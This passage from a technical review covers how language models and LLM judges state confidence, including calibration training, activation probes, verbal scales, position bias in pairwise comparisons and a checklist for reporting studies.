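Here *y* is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not. Training adjusts the model to lower this penalty over many questions, and it requires only correctness labels, not a target confidence for each question. Li and colleagues prove that the expected penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value closest to the true chance of being correct. If training reached that minimum, there would be no spread of probabilities for an expected score to use.

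Each model trained on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires several steps of reasoning. Training took four minutes on four A40 graphics processors. The table shows averages over HotpotQA and four tests the models had not trained on.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
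| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

The rise in AUROC shows that training did more than rescale the models' confidence, because a rising recalibration curve can't increase AUROC. Part of the benefit carried over to a different format. After training on percentages, the models separated correct from incorrect answers better when they had to express confidence as "high", "medium" or "low", and their average AUROC rose from 0.547 to 0.648. Li and colleagues don't show whether training makes confidence agree between two numerical scales.

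The formula assumes that each confidence value is a single token. For tokenizers that split numbers, Li and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 9 as an alternative.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, used a different training target. They sampled several answers to each question and calculated the share that gave the most common answer. They converted this share into a confidence value, using the accuracy observed for questions with similar shares. They added noise so that the model wouldn't memorise a few fixed values.

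Before training, most of GPT-4.1-mini's confidence values were around 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. Afterwards they varied more, and on new questions from GSM8K the calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and the AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The results were weaker on unfamiliar subjects. Calibration error fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal questions, but rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA.

The improvement was also specific to the task. Training a model to state its confidence in one answer didn't help it choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right, or vice versa. Training on both tasks worked better. A model trained to give well-calibrated percentages therefore may not be reliable when asked for another kind of judgement.

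### Reading certainty from activations

A linear probe computes an estimate from a model's activations instead of using a number the model writes. It multiplies each activation at one point in the model by a fixed weight and adds the results. Radharapu and colleagues trained probes to estimate whether a judge's verdict was correct, using activations from a middle layer at the last token. They chose the weights that gave the lowest Brier score on 4,000 labelled verdicts.

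The table compares the probes with stated confidence for two Llama judges, using the Kuiper statistic (lower is better). The training examples came from the two PPE collections, which cover factual correctness and human preferences.

| Test | Llama 8B, stated | Llama 8B, probe | Llama 70B, stated | Llama 70B, probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPE Correctness | 0.182 | 0.047 | 0.135 | 0.017 |
| PPE Preference | 0.173 | 0.062 | 0.123 | 0.040 |
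| JudgeBench | 0.205 | 0.072 | 0.152 | 0.062 |
| RewardBench | 0.032 | 0.120 | 0.035 | 0.065 |

The probes did worse on RewardBench. The judges were right more often there than on the training data, and the probes were too cautious. Radharapu and colleagues argue that caution is desirable where false positives have serious consequences. It is still a calibration error, and it would send reviewers many verdicts that didn't need checking.

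Much of the probes' advantage may come from the labels rather than the activations. The probes were trained on 4,000 verdicts with known correctness, while the stated confidence was not adjusted using any labels. On JudgeBench, the average AUROC over seven judges was 0.616 for the probes and 0.604 for stated confidence, so the probes were barely better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. A useful baseline for future work would be a curve fitted to the judges' stated confidence with the same labels, which might close most of the calibration gap.

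Once trained, a probe adds little computation because it uses activations the judge has already computed. Radharapu and colleagues estimate that it needs about a tenth of the computation of sampling ten verdicts. But it requires access to the judge's activations, which many commercial services don't provide, and developers may have to retrain it whenever the judge changes.

### Words and comparisons instead of numbers

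Asking for confidence in words avoids round numbers and odd endpoints, but the scale is still coarse. Before ConfTuner's training, confidence expressed in words separated correct from incorrect answers slightly worse than percentages did for all three models. Kumaran and colleagues used ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and found that the phrases the models chose separated correct from incorrect answers less well than the models' token probabilities did. Software that needs a threshold also has to convert the phrases back into numbers.

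Comparing responses directly avoids the scale more completely. It let GPT-5 separate many of the tied responses in Landesberg's experiment, but it introduces position bias.

Gondara and colleagues measured this bias by having three judges make 500 comparisons in both orders. They converted each verdict to a number from +2, a strong win for the first response, to −2, a strong win for the second. If *q* is the judge's real preference for a response and *b* is its bias towards whichever response comes first, the verdicts with that response in first and second place are

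$$v_1=q+b,\qquad v_2=-q+b$$

The bias is half the sum of the two verdicts, and the preference is half their difference (first minus second). If the verdict is +1 when a response comes first and 0 when it comes second, the preference and the bias are both 0.5.

The average bias was −0.33 for DeepSeek and Qwen, which favoured the second response, and +0.89 for Nemotron, which favoured the first. DeepSeek and Qwen showed this bias when the responses differed, but called identical responses a tie 95.8% and 99.6% of the time, so comparing a response with itself would not have revealed it. In tournaments of four, DeepSeek selected the last response listed 44.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

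Running every comparison in both orders removes a constant bias toward one position but doubles the number of comparisons. Four responses need four ratings, or twelve comparisons to cover every pair in both orders. Comparisons also can't show whether the winner is good enough to use. A practical compromise is to rate every response first and then compare only those tied for the top score, in both orders.

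### What a study should report

None of these remedies removes the need to check a particular judge on a particular scale. Gondara and colleagues recommend that studies report the exact format, the frequency of ties, any position bias and the share of replies the software could read. Jo and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on at least one other scale. Together with the other problems described above, their advice suggests a short list:

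- the full prompt and scale, including any example numbers, along with the model version, its sampling settings and the rule for unreadable replies
- the distribution of raw scores before normalization, so that readers can see favourite numbers and missed maximums
- the share of pairs with tied scores and, if the scores select responses, how often the top score is tied
- the results of scoring some of the same items again on a second scale, and again on the original scale

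The rerun on the original scale measures ordinary variation between runs. A few hundred items are usually enough. If 20% of 300 randomly chosen texts change category, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points.
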